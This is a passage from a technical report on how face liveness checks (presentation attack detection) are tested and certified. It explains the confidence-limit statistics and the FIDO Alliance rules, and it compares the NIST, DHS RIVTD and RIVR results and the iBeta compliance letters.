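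Rate limits are another difference between laboratory tests and the live service. FIDO tests should run without them, because counting blocked transactions makes PAD look more effective than it is. With the five-transaction limit on, only 75 of the 150 transactions for each species would reach PAD. If 8 of those 75 succeeded, the success rate would be 10.7% of the transactions that ran but only 5.3% of all 150. A test without the limit gives a cleaner estimate for one transaction, but the buyer has to work out separately how likely an attacker is to succeed within five tries.

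### What a report has to record

A report needs to describe the test conditions in enough detail for others to repeat the test, or at least to understand why their results differ. Most of the entries below come from the FIDO Alliance's reporting rules. The ones about hosted services follow from the problems above.

| Subject | What to record |
|---|---|
| Product | Name, version, configuration files and settings, and whether the tester used a container or the live service |
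| Hosted service | Date and time of each request, version of the app software, type of challenge, and whether the vendor could keep the pictures |
| Decision rules | Matcher and PAD thresholds, the vendor's recommended thresholds, attempts and time allowed per transaction, rate limits, and what happens after the last failed attempt |
| Setting | Type of test, place, lighting, phone models and operating system versions |
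| Volunteers | Number, age, gender and skin tone, how the tester recruited them, and how much practice they had |
| Attacks | Species, number of items and of people copied, presentations per item, any tailoring to the product, and the skill of the people presenting them |
| Pictures | Whether they are new, sequestered or public |
| Failures | Number of non-responses for attacks and for real faces, the counting rule, and every excluded case with the reason |
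| Results | The rate for each species with its numerator and denominator, the worst species, and the error rates for real users at the same settings |

The FIDO Alliance also requires a log of every interaction with the product, including practice attempts and threshold changes, with the time, the tester, the expected outcome and the actual outcome. The times are especially useful for a hosted service, because a tester who later learns of an update can separate the results from before and after it. Repeating a small set of presentations at the start and end of the test would help detect an unannounced update. The tester can resubmit the same pictures for passive PAD, but needs to bring back the same volunteers and attack items on the last day for a check that requires a live response.

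## How many attacks must a test include?

If a service accepts 1% of paper masks, a tester who presents 150 masks has a 22% chance of seeing every one rejected and reporting an acceptance rate of 0%. iBeta (2023) presented 150 attacks from each of five species to Amazon's liveness check and none got through, but the true acceptance rate for any of the species could still have been above zero. Testers can't prove that a rate is zero, but they can calculate how high it might plausibly be.

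### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the true chance that an attack succeeds, and assume for now that the $N$ attacks are independent. The chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper limit, $p_u$, is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p_u)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains that medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, considers the rule satisfactory for about 30 or more trials. With 10 trials it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

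Other confidence levels need other multipliers, such as 4.6 for 99%. The FIDO Alliance works at 80% confidence, where the limit is $1.61/N$.

| Independent attacks, none accepted | 80% upper limit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.2% | 18.1% |
| 150 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 750 | 0.21% | 0.40% |
| 3,000 | 0.05% | 0.10% |

A 95% limit of 2.0% means that a service with a rate of 2.0% or more would have a clean run, with no attacks accepted, at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 2.0%. At 80% confidence, a service exactly at the limit would have a clean run one time in five.

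The rule also means that a tester needs at least 3,000 attacks, with none accepted, to show with 95% confidence that a service accepts fewer than 0.1% of attacks. A service with a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would still fail this test 26% of the time by accepting at least one attack.

### When some attacks succeed

Under the companion "rule of 30" in Mansfield and Wayman's *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (2002), a tester needs at least 30 errors to have 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. For a margin of 50%, about 11 errors are enough. The FIDO Alliance's 150 transactions per species would produce about 10 acceptances at its limit of 7%, so the observed rate could easily be 50% above or below the true one. Thirty acceptances at that rate would take about 430 independent attacks. Iyer warns against testing until 30 errors occur, because the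 length of the test can't then be known in advance.

The FIDO Alliance applies its 7% limit to the observed acceptance rate, which allows 10 acceptances in 150 transactions. Ten acceptances are 6.7%, but the upper confidence bound on the true rate is 9.0% at 80% confidence and 11% at 95%, even if the transactions are independent. A service that accepts 10% of paper masks in the long run would pass the paper-mask test about one time in nine.

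The FIDO Alliance is stricter about FAR and FRR, requiring the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to fall below the limit. The same rule for attacks would cut the number of successful attacks permitted from 10 to 7. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by chance. Most vendors probably do, but a pass doesn't show which ones did.

### Why 750 attacks are not 750 attacks

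Adding up five species with 150 clean attacks each gives 0 out of 750 and a limit of 0.4%, five times better than the limit for one species. The lower figure is correct only for the average of the five rates. If $p_1, \dots, p_5$ are the true rates, the chance of a completely clean test is

$$\prod_{s=1}^{5}(1-p_s)^{150} \approx e^{-150\,(p_1+\dots+p_5)}$$

The chance that a test has no accepted attacks depends only on the sum of the species' acceptance rates, and such a result limits that sum to 2.0%. Five species at 0.4% each would fit that limit, as would four at 0% and one at 2.0%. In the second case, an attacker who knew about the weak species would succeed five times as often as the pooled limit of 0.4% suggests. To show that every species is below 0.4%, the tester would need about 750 attacks with each, or 3,750 in total, with none accepted.

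### Fifteen faces, ten tries each

*Measuring Verification Device Error Rates* compares the people in a test to a crate of biased coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. Tossing one coin many times reveals a lot about that coin but little about the rest of the crate. Similarly, testing one attack item many times reveals little about other items. The FIDO Alliance's 150 transactions per species use only 15 items, ten times each.

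In the extreme case, each mask either always gets in or never does. Ten tries with a mask then provide no more information than one, so the test has 15 independent results instead of 150. With no acceptances, the 95% upper limit rises from 2.0% to 18%. The correct limit is probably somewhere between the two, but the tester can't work out where, because measuring how strongly results cluster by mask requires some successful attacks. Atkinson and Schuckers (2004), in *Approximate Confidence Intervals for Estimation of Matching Error Rates*, adjust the interval for this clustering, which they model from the results of each person's attempts.

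Mansfield and Wayman give a formula for the case where some attempts do produce errors. They wrote it for genuine users, but it works equally well for masks. With $n$ masks, an acceptance rate $p_i$ for mask $i$ and an average rate $\bar p$, the variance of the average is

$$V = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of $V$. If a test records 10 acceptances in 150 transactions, an average of 6.7%, the standard error depends on how those acceptances are spread across the masks. It is 2.5 percentage points if five masks each succeeded twice, 4.5 points if two masks each succeeded five times, and 6.7 points if one mask succeeded all ten times. A tester who treated the 150 transactions as independent would calculate 2.0 points in all three cases. Mansfield and Wayman note that people have sometimes made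 this mistake.

They recommend recruiting as many people as practicable before collecting several attempts from each. This is easier for some attack species than others. Each silicone mask cost Ramachandra and colleagues about $4,000, so 15 masks would cost $60,000 and 150 would cost $600,000. Printing 150 photographs costs almost nothing, so the main expense is finding 150 volunteers to enrol.

### Bootstrapping over people

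Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty in a rate by treating the people in the test as a stand-in for the whole population and repeatedly drawing new test groups from them. The FIDO Alliance specifies the following steps for FAR, here with 245 volunteers:

1. Draw 245 volunteers at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some volunteers will appear twice or more and others not at all.
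2. For each volunteer drawn, draw 244 references belonging to other people, again with replacement.
3. For each volunteer drawn, draw as many of their stored transactions as they made, also with replacement.
4. Calculate the FAR of this new set.
5. Repeat the process at least 1,000 times and find the value that 80% of the results fall below. The product passes if that value is under the limit.

The draw selects volunteers first, so leaving out a volunteer also leaves out all their attempts. If a few volunteers cause most of the errors, the FAR will vary more from one set to the next, and the upper limit will rise. In the FIDO Alliance's simulation, with five transactions per volunteer and 298,900 comparisons, a product could make 23 false acceptances (about 1 in 13,000) and keep its upper limit at 1 in 10,000. The simulation scattered those errors at random, so a product whose errors cluster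 around a few people would have to make fewer to keep the same limit.

This method may still understate the uncertainty. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, tested several bootstraps on artificial data with 50 people and five images each. Resampling only one of the two people in each comparison made the intervals for FAR too narrow. The FIDO Alliance's version draws references separately for each volunteer, so it probably has some of the same weakness when a few references match unusually many strangers. Fogliato and colleagues recommend a formula, the Wilson interval, adjusted for people who appear in several comparisons.

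Bootstrapping is also unreliable when there are few errors. If there are none, every resampled set has an error rate of zero, so the upper limit is zero too. This is why the FIDO Alliance switches to $1.61/N$ in that case. If one of 15 masks always succeeds and the rest never do, 36% of the resampled sets leave out the successful mask. The bootstrap's 80% upper limit is 13%, while an exact calculation for one success in 15 gives 19%.

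The FIDO Alliance doesn't ask testers to bootstrap attack rates, but some researchers do. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) compares prompts for a system that detects morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces. One prompt missed 12.5 percentage points more attacks than another, and a bootstrap over the 40 test subjects gave an interval of 6.7 to 18.3 points for the difference. The better prompt missed fewer attacks for 13 subjects and the same number for the other 27.

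*A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* (2026), a study of attacks on iris recognition, instead resampled individual samples and got mostly narrow intervals. The paper attributes this partly to the large number of samples, but the intervals would be too narrow if many samples came from the same few eyes.

### 245 people or 15

A test of $n$ people produces $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of strangers, and software can compare them all from stored selfies. The number of attack items grows only in proportion to $n$, and somebody has to make each item and hold it up to a camera. The FIDO Alliance asks for 245 people when it certifies the face recognition in a device at a FAR of 1 in 10,000. For selfie checks, it asks for 100 or 25 people, depending on the level.

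| Rate | People | Number counted | 80% limit with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR, device | 245 | 29,890 pairs | 0.005% |
| FAR, selfie check, level 2 | 100 | 4,950 pairs | 0.033% |
| FAR, selfie check, level 1 | 25 | 300 pairs | 0.54% |
| FRR, selfie check, level 2 | 100 | 100 people | 1.6% |
| IAPAR, one species | 15 | 15 items | 10.7% |

The last row applies the FIDO Alliance's method for FRR, which counts each person once however many transactions they made. The Alliance doesn't calculate an upper limit for IAPAR, and it could hardly enforce one with 15 items, because even a product that stopped every attack would have an upper limit above 7%. A laboratory would need at least 23 items per species for such a product to pass.

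The 29,890 pairs aren't fully independent either, since each volunteer appears in 244 of them. If each volunteer appeared only once, 245 people would give only 122 pairs. But Mansfield and Wayman report that comparing every volunteer with every other still reduces the uncertainty, and Fogliato and colleagues found that the overlap between pairs matters less when errors are rare. The evidence for a low FAR is therefore much stronger than 122 independent pairs would provide.

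Vendors often print the FAR and IAPAR side by side, for example 0.01% and 0%. If the 0% comes from 15 masks with ten tries each, it doesn't show that the true IAPAR is lower than the FAR. The true IAPAR could be as high as 2% if the tries are independent, or 18% if they aren't, which is 200 or 1,800 times the FAR.

### Worst, average and pooled rates

Once some attacks succeed, a tester with several species can summarise them in at least three ways. Suppose a laboratory gets these results, and has made far fewer masks because they take longer to produce:

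| Species | Attacks | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper prints | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Screen replays | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Paper masks | 100 | 12 | 12% |

The pooled rate, 21 out of 700 or 3%, is the share of this laboratory's attacks that succeeded, and it would change if the laboratory made more masks. The average of the three rates, 5%, is the expected success rate of an attacker who picks a species at random. The worst rate, 12%, applies to an attacker who has found out that masks work. A bank estimating its losses might want to weight the three rates by the attacks it actually receives. If 90% of those are prints, 9% are replays and 1% are masks, the service will accept about 1.2% of them. That estimate will no longer hold once fraudsters learn to make masks.

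The FIDO Alliance allows a selfie check to accept at most 4% of all attacks, or 84 of 2,100 transactions. This pooled rate equals the average of the species' rates because every species gets 150 transactions. A product could accept 10 attacks from each of eight species, 80 in all, and still pass.

Luck affects the worst rate most. If a service's true acceptance rate is 3% for each of 14 species, and a test includes 150 independent attacks per species, at least one species will show 8 or more acceptances (5.3% or higher) about 70% of the time. A tester who concludes that the service is weakest against that species would be wrong, because the true rate is the same for all 14.

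Choosing an attack design before the main test can also lead a laboratory to overstate the acceptance rate. ISO/IEC recommends iterative testing to find effective attack items, which is sensible because an attacker would keep trying designs until one worked. But a tester who tries 20 designs and keeps the most successful has probably picked one that was both effective and lucky in the trials. The laboratory can avoid the overstatement by leaving out the trial results and testing the chosen design again, preferably with copies of the faces of people who took no part in the trials.

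## What have government tests of competing vendors found?

The US government has run three competitive tests of face presentation attack detection (PAD): one by NIST in 2023, and two by the Department of Homeland Security in 2024 and 2025. In each test, at least one product stopped every print and screen replay, and the gap between the best and worst products was very wide. In a competitive test, one tester runs every product on the same kinds of attack under the same rules. When each vendor pays for its own test, differences between the results may come from the attacks, the room or a small sample.

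### NIST's 2023 test

Developers submitted the algorithms, which NIST calls prototypes, in January and February 2023. The results are dated but still useful because Ngan and colleagues published every algorithm's result for every attack type. NIST ran the algorithms on about 21,000 pictures of real faces and about 20,000 of attacks in nine categories. All 82 algorithms checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion.

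NIST summarised each algorithm with two figures. To measure APCER at 1% BPCER, NIST set the threshold so that the algorithm flagged 1% of real faces, or about 212 of the 21,218, then counted the attacks that got through. To measure BPCER at 1% APCER, NIST set the threshold so that the algorithm missed 1% of the attacks of one type, then counted the real faces it flagged. Ngan and colleagues suggest the first figure for border gates, where attacks are rare and every false alarm takes up staff time, and the second for access to bank accounts, where a missed attack is expensive.

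The best results for impersonation were as follows. The fourth column gives the tenth-best algorithm on the first figure.

| Attack type | Pictures | Attacks missed at 1% BPCER, best | Attacks missed at 1% BPCER, tenth | Real faces flagged at 1% APCER, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints and screens | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Prints and screens, cropped | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Silicone masks | 207 | 0% | 6% | 0.03% |
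| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 6.9% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 59% | 20% |

Four algorithms missed no prints or screens. Most of those pictures showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it, and NIST made a second version, zoomed in to hide both. Idemia's algorithm went from missing 0% to missing 2.8% on the zoomed pictures. An algorithm from Alice Biometrics, which had also missed none, fell out of the top ten, so it missed about 6% or more. Some algorithms were probably relying on the edges and hands more than on the face. The second row is more relevant to a buyer whose app crops the selfie tightly before sending it to PAD.

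The best algorithm missed 13% of Type 4 attacks. NIST kept secret what a Type 4 attack is, so a bank can't tell whether its attackers are likely to use one. The field as a whole did much worse than the table suggests, with the median algorithm missing 90% of Type 1 attacks.

NIST's ranges for these figures can understate the uncertainty. For silicone masks, it reports the best result as 0 ± 0, because a bootstrap on a sample with no errors always gives a range of zero. By the rule of three, no misses in 207 independent pictures would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%, and that limit would be higher if the pictures show only a handful of masks.

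### One algorithm, six attack types

Different companies ranked first in different rows of the table, but a customer normally buys one product. The second algorithm from ID R&D, an American company, is the clearest example of a single product that did well across impersonation types, because it reached the top ten for every one.

| Attack type | Attacks missed at 1% BPCER | Real faces flagged at 1% APCER |
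|---|---|---|
| Prints and screens | 0% | 0.01% |
| Prints and screens, cropped | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Silicone masks | 2% | 1.2% |
| Type 1 | 10% | 8.2% |
| Type 4 | 42% | 39.5% |
| Type 7 | 42% | 35.6% |

The first column of rates uses a single threshold, which NIST set on real faces before looking at any attack type, while the second uses a different threshold for each of the six types. A live service has one threshold, whichever type of attack comes. To miss at most 1% of every type, this algorithm would need the strictest of the six thresholds and would flag 39.5% of real faces, compared with 0.01% at the threshold for prints.

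NIST's rule for failures also produced some odd rankings. One of iProov's two algorithms came first on Type 1 by the second figure, flagging 6.9% of real faces, but joint last by the first figure, missing 100% of attacks. It came joint last because it returned no answer for 1.6% of the real faces. NIST gave every failure the highest possible suspicion score, so the algorithm flagged at least 1.6% of real faces at any usable threshold. NIST could get down to 1% only by raising the threshold above the top of the scale, where nothing counts as an attack. The rule helped the algorithm on attacks, because its failures on 10.2% of the Type 1 pictures counted as detected attacks. For a service that refuses people when the software fails, the 6.9% fairly describes the algorithm and the 100% can be ignored.

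### Videos, combinations and evasion

Some attacks look convincing in one frame and less so in motion, so NIST also compared videos with still pictures from the same session. Several algorithms did better on videos. At 1% BPCER, one from the Thai company Kasikorn Labs missed 10% of the attacks in stills and 4% in videos. Kakao Brain's second algorithm did worse on videos, missing 4% of the attacks compared with 1% in stills.

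The comparison used only 79 impersonation attacks: 54 screen replays, 15 Type 1 attacks and 10 silicone masks. Each attack is worth 1.3 percentage points, so Kakao Brain's decline was from one miss to three. The share of real people flagged at an APCER of 1% or lower is even less stable. With 79 attacks, that APCER allows no misses, so the least suspicious attack sets the threshold. That is how an algorithm from HyperVerge could flag 100% of real people in stills and 7% in videos. The ten mask videos are too few to support any conclusion about masks.

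Ngan and colleagues combined four good algorithms, from CyberLink, ID R&D, Kakao Brain and STCON, by adding up their suspicion scores and applying one threshold to the sum. At 1% BPCER the combination missed 0.4% of Type 1 attacks, against 7% for the best single algorithm. The miss rate fell from 1.2% to 0.6% on Type 7 and from 0.5% to 0% on cropped prints and screens, but only from 13% to 10% on Type 4. Adding scores helps when the algorithms make different mistakes, and Type 4 seems to have fooled most of them.

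NIST picked the four because they had done well on these same pictures, so the gain on new attacks might be smaller. Running them one after another on NIST's machine would take about 11 seconds per picture. A combination can also do worse than its best member. For evasion, four algorithms together missed 15% of cropped prints and screens, while one of them, from Onfido, missed 7% by itself.

Evasion was generally harder to detect. NIST ran the impersonation and evasion detection functions of CyberLink's second algorithm on the same 207 silicone mask pictures. The impersonation function missed 1% of them, and the evasion function missed 60%. On Type 4 attacks, the rates were 13% and 63%. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers aimed the two functions at different attacks. A company that wants to stop people from opening second accounts therefore can't rely on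 a vendor's impersonation result, even for the same attack item.

NIST also looked briefly at whether the algorithms flagged real people from some groups more often than others. It set each threshold to flag 3% of white men and found differences that varied by algorithm, with no obvious trend against any one group.

### The 2024 demonstration: real phones and real users

The algorithms in NIST's test analyzed stored pictures, so the test could not show how often a customer holding a phone would get through. The Department of Homeland Security addressed this in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), which had a separate track for presentation attack detection (PAD). According to Biometric Update, the Department accepted six of the eight active systems that applied and 15 of the 17 passive ones, and 661 volunteers took selfies on iPhones and Android phones. The active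 systems ran live, while the passive ones ran on stored samples.

The Department asked vendors to configure their products to flag about 1% of real users, and set a benchmark of under 3% for both BPCER and APCER. It also set benchmarks for speed and, for the active systems, user satisfaction. Vendors had to choose their settings before the test, whereas NIST had chosen each algorithm's threshold afterwards, using the test pictures. The demonstration therefore measured both how well a product separated real faces from fakes and how well its vendor could predict the product's behaviour.

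None of the active systems met the BPCER benchmark, and their BPCERs ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* puts the median active system's success rate with real users at 85%. The active systems rejected 9% of users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. Their transactions took between 22 and 40 seconds. The passive systems did far better with real users. Nine of the 15 met the BPCER benchmark and the median one made no errors, though the worst accepted only 62% of genuine faces.

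The order was less clear for attacks. The Department divided its attacks into classes A, B and C, from the easiest to the most sophisticated. It counted each active system once on iPhone and once on Android, for 12 combinations. Ten of the 12 met the APCER benchmark for class A, but only six met it for class B and six for class C. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack.

Even for the simplest attacks, screens and printouts, the median error rate was 2% but the worst system's was 88%. The Department had chosen these 21 products as broadly representative of the state of the art, so a buyer who assumed that any one of them would stop a printed photo could have been badly wrong.

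Biometric Update reports more than 1,200 attacks in total but does not break them down by system. How low an APCER each of the four perfect scores supports depends on how many attacks that system faced. If one system faced all 1,200 and the attacks were independent, the 95% upper limit on its APCER would be 0.25%. If the attacks were split evenly among the six active systems, each would have faced 200, and the limit would be 1.5%. If those 200 were split evenly into three classes, each class would have about 67 attacks and a limit of 4.4%, which is above the 3% benchmark.

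Results also varied by phone. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* identifies ID R&D's product as one of the two passive systems that stopped every attack. It met the BPCER benchmark on both Android models but missed it on the iPhone 14. The other passive system missed the benchmark on all three phones. None of the four products that stopped every attack also kept its errors on real users under 3% on every phone. Idemia's active system was among the four. It met the satisfaction benchmark on both platforms and, by the company's account, performed best overall.

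### The 2025 rally: one passive system under the limit

The Department ran its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025 and published the PAD results in early 2026. A separate track tested matching, and there demographically similar strangers produced 11 times as many false matches for the median system. According to Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, the PAD test used 645 volunteers and the same three phone models as Howard and colleagues' low-light study. Six active and 12 passive systems took part.

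Paravision describes class A as low-effort attacks such as printouts and screen replays, class B as masks and cut-out photos, and class C as specialised hardware and other expensive methods. These classes resemble the FIDO Alliance's levels A to C but don't match them exactly. For instance, the FIDO Alliance puts a video played on a screen at level B, while the rally's class A includes screen replays in general.

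For each measure, the Department set a threshold that a usable product should meet and a stricter goal. The BPCER threshold was 5%. The APCER threshold must have been at least 3.3%, because Idemia met it with a rate of 3.3%, and the APCER goal must have been below 1.7%, because Paravision missed it with a rate of 1.7%.

Biometric Update reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the BPCER threshold or goal, but only Paravision's met the APCER threshold, with an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. Among the active systems, three met an APCER limit and two met the BPCER threshold. Only Idemia's met every threshold.

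The Department published the results under aliases such as PAD-A2 and PAD-P9 (A for active, P for passive), and five vendors have since said which ones were theirs. Putting their statements together gives this picture:

| Alias | Vendor | Real users refused (BPCER) | Attacks missed (APCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Aware | Under 5% | Over the threshold |
| A2 | Identy.io | 6% | 0% |
| A4 | Incode | Over 5% | Within the threshold |
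| A5 | Idemia | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| P1 | Incode | Under 5% | About 14% |
| P2 | Aware | Under 5% | Over the threshold |
| P9 | Paravision | Under 0.5% | 1.7% |

Some entries are deductions. Aware's and Idemia's systems were the only two active systems that met the BPCER threshold, so Incode's A4 must have missed it. Incode reports that A4 met three of the four thresholds, so it must have met the one for APCER. Identy.io's and Idemia's systems are the other two of the three that met the APCER threshold, so Aware's A1 missed it. The 14% for Incode's passive system is based on Incode's statement that the system had the second-lowest APCER of the passive systems and Paravision's statement that the next-best rate was eight times Paravision's own.

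### How to read 0%, 1.7% and 6%

Incode explains that the rally's published APCER is the rate for the worst attack subtype within the worst attack class. In its example, the rally would report 13% for a system that stops three subtypes completely and misses 13% of a fourth. A vendor that scored 3.3% in the rally might therefore have as good a product as one that advertises a pooled 1% from another test.

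The rule also explains Aware's results. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's active system blocked every class A and B attack and its passive system blocked every class C attack, but neither met the APCER threshold. The active system must therefore have accepted too many class C attacks, and the passive system too many from class A or B. Effort was again a poor guide to success against the passive system, since cheaper attacks worked and the expensive ones failed.

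Identy.io's 0% attack acceptance is the strongest security result in the rally. The vendor's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), reports a BPCER of 3.4% on Android and about 6% on the iPhone, so the system missed the 5% threshold only on the iPhone. The gap between Identy.io and Idemia was also small. If all 645 volunteers used every active system, Idemia refused about 31 of them and Identy.io about 39. If fewer did, the difference comes from even fewer people. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* adds that Identy.io's system had the highest satisfaction rate, 96.3%, and the shortest average transaction among the active systems, at about 18 seconds.

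None of the vendors' statements includes the number of attacks. The rates would fit 60 attacks in the worst subtype, where one miss is 1.7%, two are 3.3%, and eight, which would be eight times Paravision's rate, are 13.3%. That is a guess, and 120 attacks would fit too. With 60 attacks, Paravision and Idemia were one miss apart, and the 95% upper limits on the miss rates would be 4.9% for Identy.io, 7.7% for Paravision and 10.1% for Idemia, so the order of the top three could easily change in a repeat test. Incode's eight misses would be harder to explain by chance.

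Taken as a whole, the rally results point against Paravision's claim that they prove passive PAD has overtaken active PAD. Paravision's own passive system did well, beating Idemia's active system on both error rates, but it did not beat Identy.io's active system on attacks. The other 11 passive systems all missed the APCER threshold, while half of the active ones met it. Paravision's claim that its system is ten times faster than Idemia's compares the 2.3 seconds its software took to process a sample with the 23 seconds Idemia's whole transaction took, including the user's part. The attack rates of the passive and active groups aren't strictly comparable either, because the passive systems again judged samples that somebody else had captured.

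Vendors took part under aliases, and the five identified vendors account for only seven of the 18 entries. A vendor with a poor result has little reason to come forward. Biometric Update describes PAD-A6 as the worst active system in every category, and its owner is still anonymous. A buyer can ask a vendor whether it took part, in which year and under which alias. The year matters because the Department reassigned aliases. For example, PAD-P9 was ID R&D in 2024 and Paravision in 2025.

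### Is the software getting better?

Paravision took part in both Homeland Security programmes. Its *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor* gives its earlier result, under the alias P8, as an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 0.3%. In the rally, its APCER was about half that and its BPCER was slightly higher. Idemia's active system stopped every attack in 2024 but missed 3.3% of attacks of the worst subtype in 2025.

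The attacks changed between the 2024 and 2025 programmes, so these results don't show that Paravision improved or that Idemia got worse. Idemia's 2025 system may have faced a new attack subtype that its 2024 version would also have missed. Four of 21 systems stopped every attack in 2024 and one of 18 did in 2025, but the drop could be due to weaker products, harder attacks or different entrants.

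The rules changed too.

| | NIST, 2023 | Demonstration, 2024 | Rally, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 82 passive | 6 active, 15 passive | 6 active, 12 passive |
| Who set the threshold | NIST, after the run | Vendor, in advance | Vendor, in advance |
| BPCER limit | Fixed at 1% | 3% | 5% |
| APCER limit | None | 3% | At least 3.3% |
| Attacks reported | Each type separately | Each class, and the worst species | Worst subtype of the worst class |

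The BPCER limit was looser in 2025 than in 2024, so a product could fail in 2024 and pass in 2025 without any change. The best BPCER for an active system in 2024, 3.5%, missed that year's limit but would have easily met the 2025 one. Idemia's 4.8% passed in 2025 but would have failed in 2024. More active systems now meet the government's usability standard, but that alone does not show that the software has improved.

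ID R&D's results show how little carries over from NIST's test to another. Its algorithm missed 42% of attacks of two undisclosed types in NIST's 2023 test, while its product missed no attacks in another programme's 2024 test. The company had a year or more to improve, but the 2024 test may not have included those two types. Nobody outside the programmes can check, because NIST hasn't named the types.

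The three tests suggest that several vendors have offered good detection of prints and screens since at least 2023. Some systems still lack it, given the 88% miss rate in 2024 and the several systems in the rally that, according to Identy.io, were still vulnerable to class A attacks. Vendors still differ in how well they detect harder attacks, and low attack rates often came with high refusal rates for real people. Paravision's 2025 result is the best evidence that a passive product can keep both rates low, although it is one product in one test.

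To measure progress properly, a tester would have to hold either the attacks or the product constant. The simplest way is to keep part of the old attack collection secret and test new products on both it and the new attacks. The tester could also run a vendor's old version on the new attacks. Idemia's 2025 version missed 3.3% of the subtype. If its 2024 version missed 10% of the same attacks, the product improved even though its published miss rate rose from zero.

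*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Department is extending the rally to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the second rally will use tougher datasets, so a vendor's APCER may rise even if its software has improved. The Department also plans to repeat the tests regularly and to name the vendors in the third rally's results, so readers would no longer have to guess which vendor is behind each alias.

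## What does a certificate or test letter prove?

A vendor that took part in none of the government tests can still show a buyer a certificate or a laboratory's letter, usually from a test the vendor paid for. The test may be thorough, but it covers one version of one product under one set of rules, and the rules differ from test to test more than vendors' web pages suggest.

### The letter on Amazon's liveness check

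On 19 October 2023 iBeta issued a short public letter about Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness. Its testers had spent two weeks presenting attacks to version 1.0 of the application on a Samsung Galaxy S21 running Android 12, connected to version 3.4.15.0 of the component on Amazon's servers. For each of five attack species they made 150 attack presentations and 50 bona fide ones, alternating one real face with three attacks. A presentation passed if its liveness score was 50% or more. None of the 750 attacks passed, so the APCER was 0%.

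The real faces were used to check that the application was still working and hadn't started rejecting everyone. Readers need to know how many of them passed, but iBeta left the BPCER to a final report that isn't public. AWS itself stated in its service card that all the real users passed.

The people whose faces iBeta copied cooperated fully and supplied high-quality samples, so the testers had better material than many fraudsters would. But the testers spent at most 24 hours on each species and used only what iBeta calls mid-level methods, as its contract with Amazon specified.

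iBeta doesn't name the five species in the letter, so a bank worried about deepfakes on a tablet can't tell whether the test included any. Nor does it give the number of people copied, the number of attack items or the lighting. With 150 independent attacks, a clean result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2% for a species, and the limit is higher if the testers reused a few items many times. iBeta also doesn't state how many attacks could have succeeded before it would have refused to issue the letter.

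A customer whose setup differs from iBeta's can carry over only part of the result:

| Customer's setup | What follows from the letter |
|---|---|
| Same phone and version, cut-off of 80 | The same 750 attacks would fail, but more real users might too |
| Same phone and version, cut-off of 40 | No rate, because an attack that scored 45 failed at iBeta and would now pass |
| Another phone, cut-off of 50 | No rate for that phone |
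| Same phone, newer version on Amazon's servers | No rate for that version |

The phone matters because Amazon's check depends on its screen and camera. A clean result on one phone makes a low attack rate on another more plausible, but it doesn't supply a number. (The letter does carry over from PAD to a complete service. If a bank refuses everyone who fails the liveness check, adding a matcher can't let any of those 750 attacks back in.)

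### What "compliant with ISO/IEC 30107-3" means

iBeta concludes that it tested the application to ISO/IEC 30107-3 and found it "in compliance with Level 2". The standard describes how to run and report the test, while Level 2 is iBeta's own category. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a page from a security vendor, calls confusing the two the industry's most repeated mistake and finds it even in tenders. iBeta sorts its levels by the time, skill, equipment and cost that an attack item takes to make. In the letter it describes Level 2 as the second of three, but it only began offering Level 3 tests later, starting with faces, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*.

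According to ISO (2023), ISO/IEC 30107-3 establishes methods for assessing PAD, rules for reporting the results and a classification of known attack types. Its scope excludes "overall system-level security or vulnerability assessment". The standard sets no maximum APCER, so a test that follows it complies whether the product misses 40% of paper masks or 0%.

Buyers nevertheless ask for compliance as if it were a grade. The testing laboratory iBeta writes in *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) that most businesses and some government bodies require the products they consider to conform to ISO 30107 testing. iBeta sells such tests, so it has a reason to stress the demand. A tender that asks only for compliance would admit the product that misses 40% of masks. To exclude it, the buyer has to specify a maximum miss rate, the attack species and the number of attacks.

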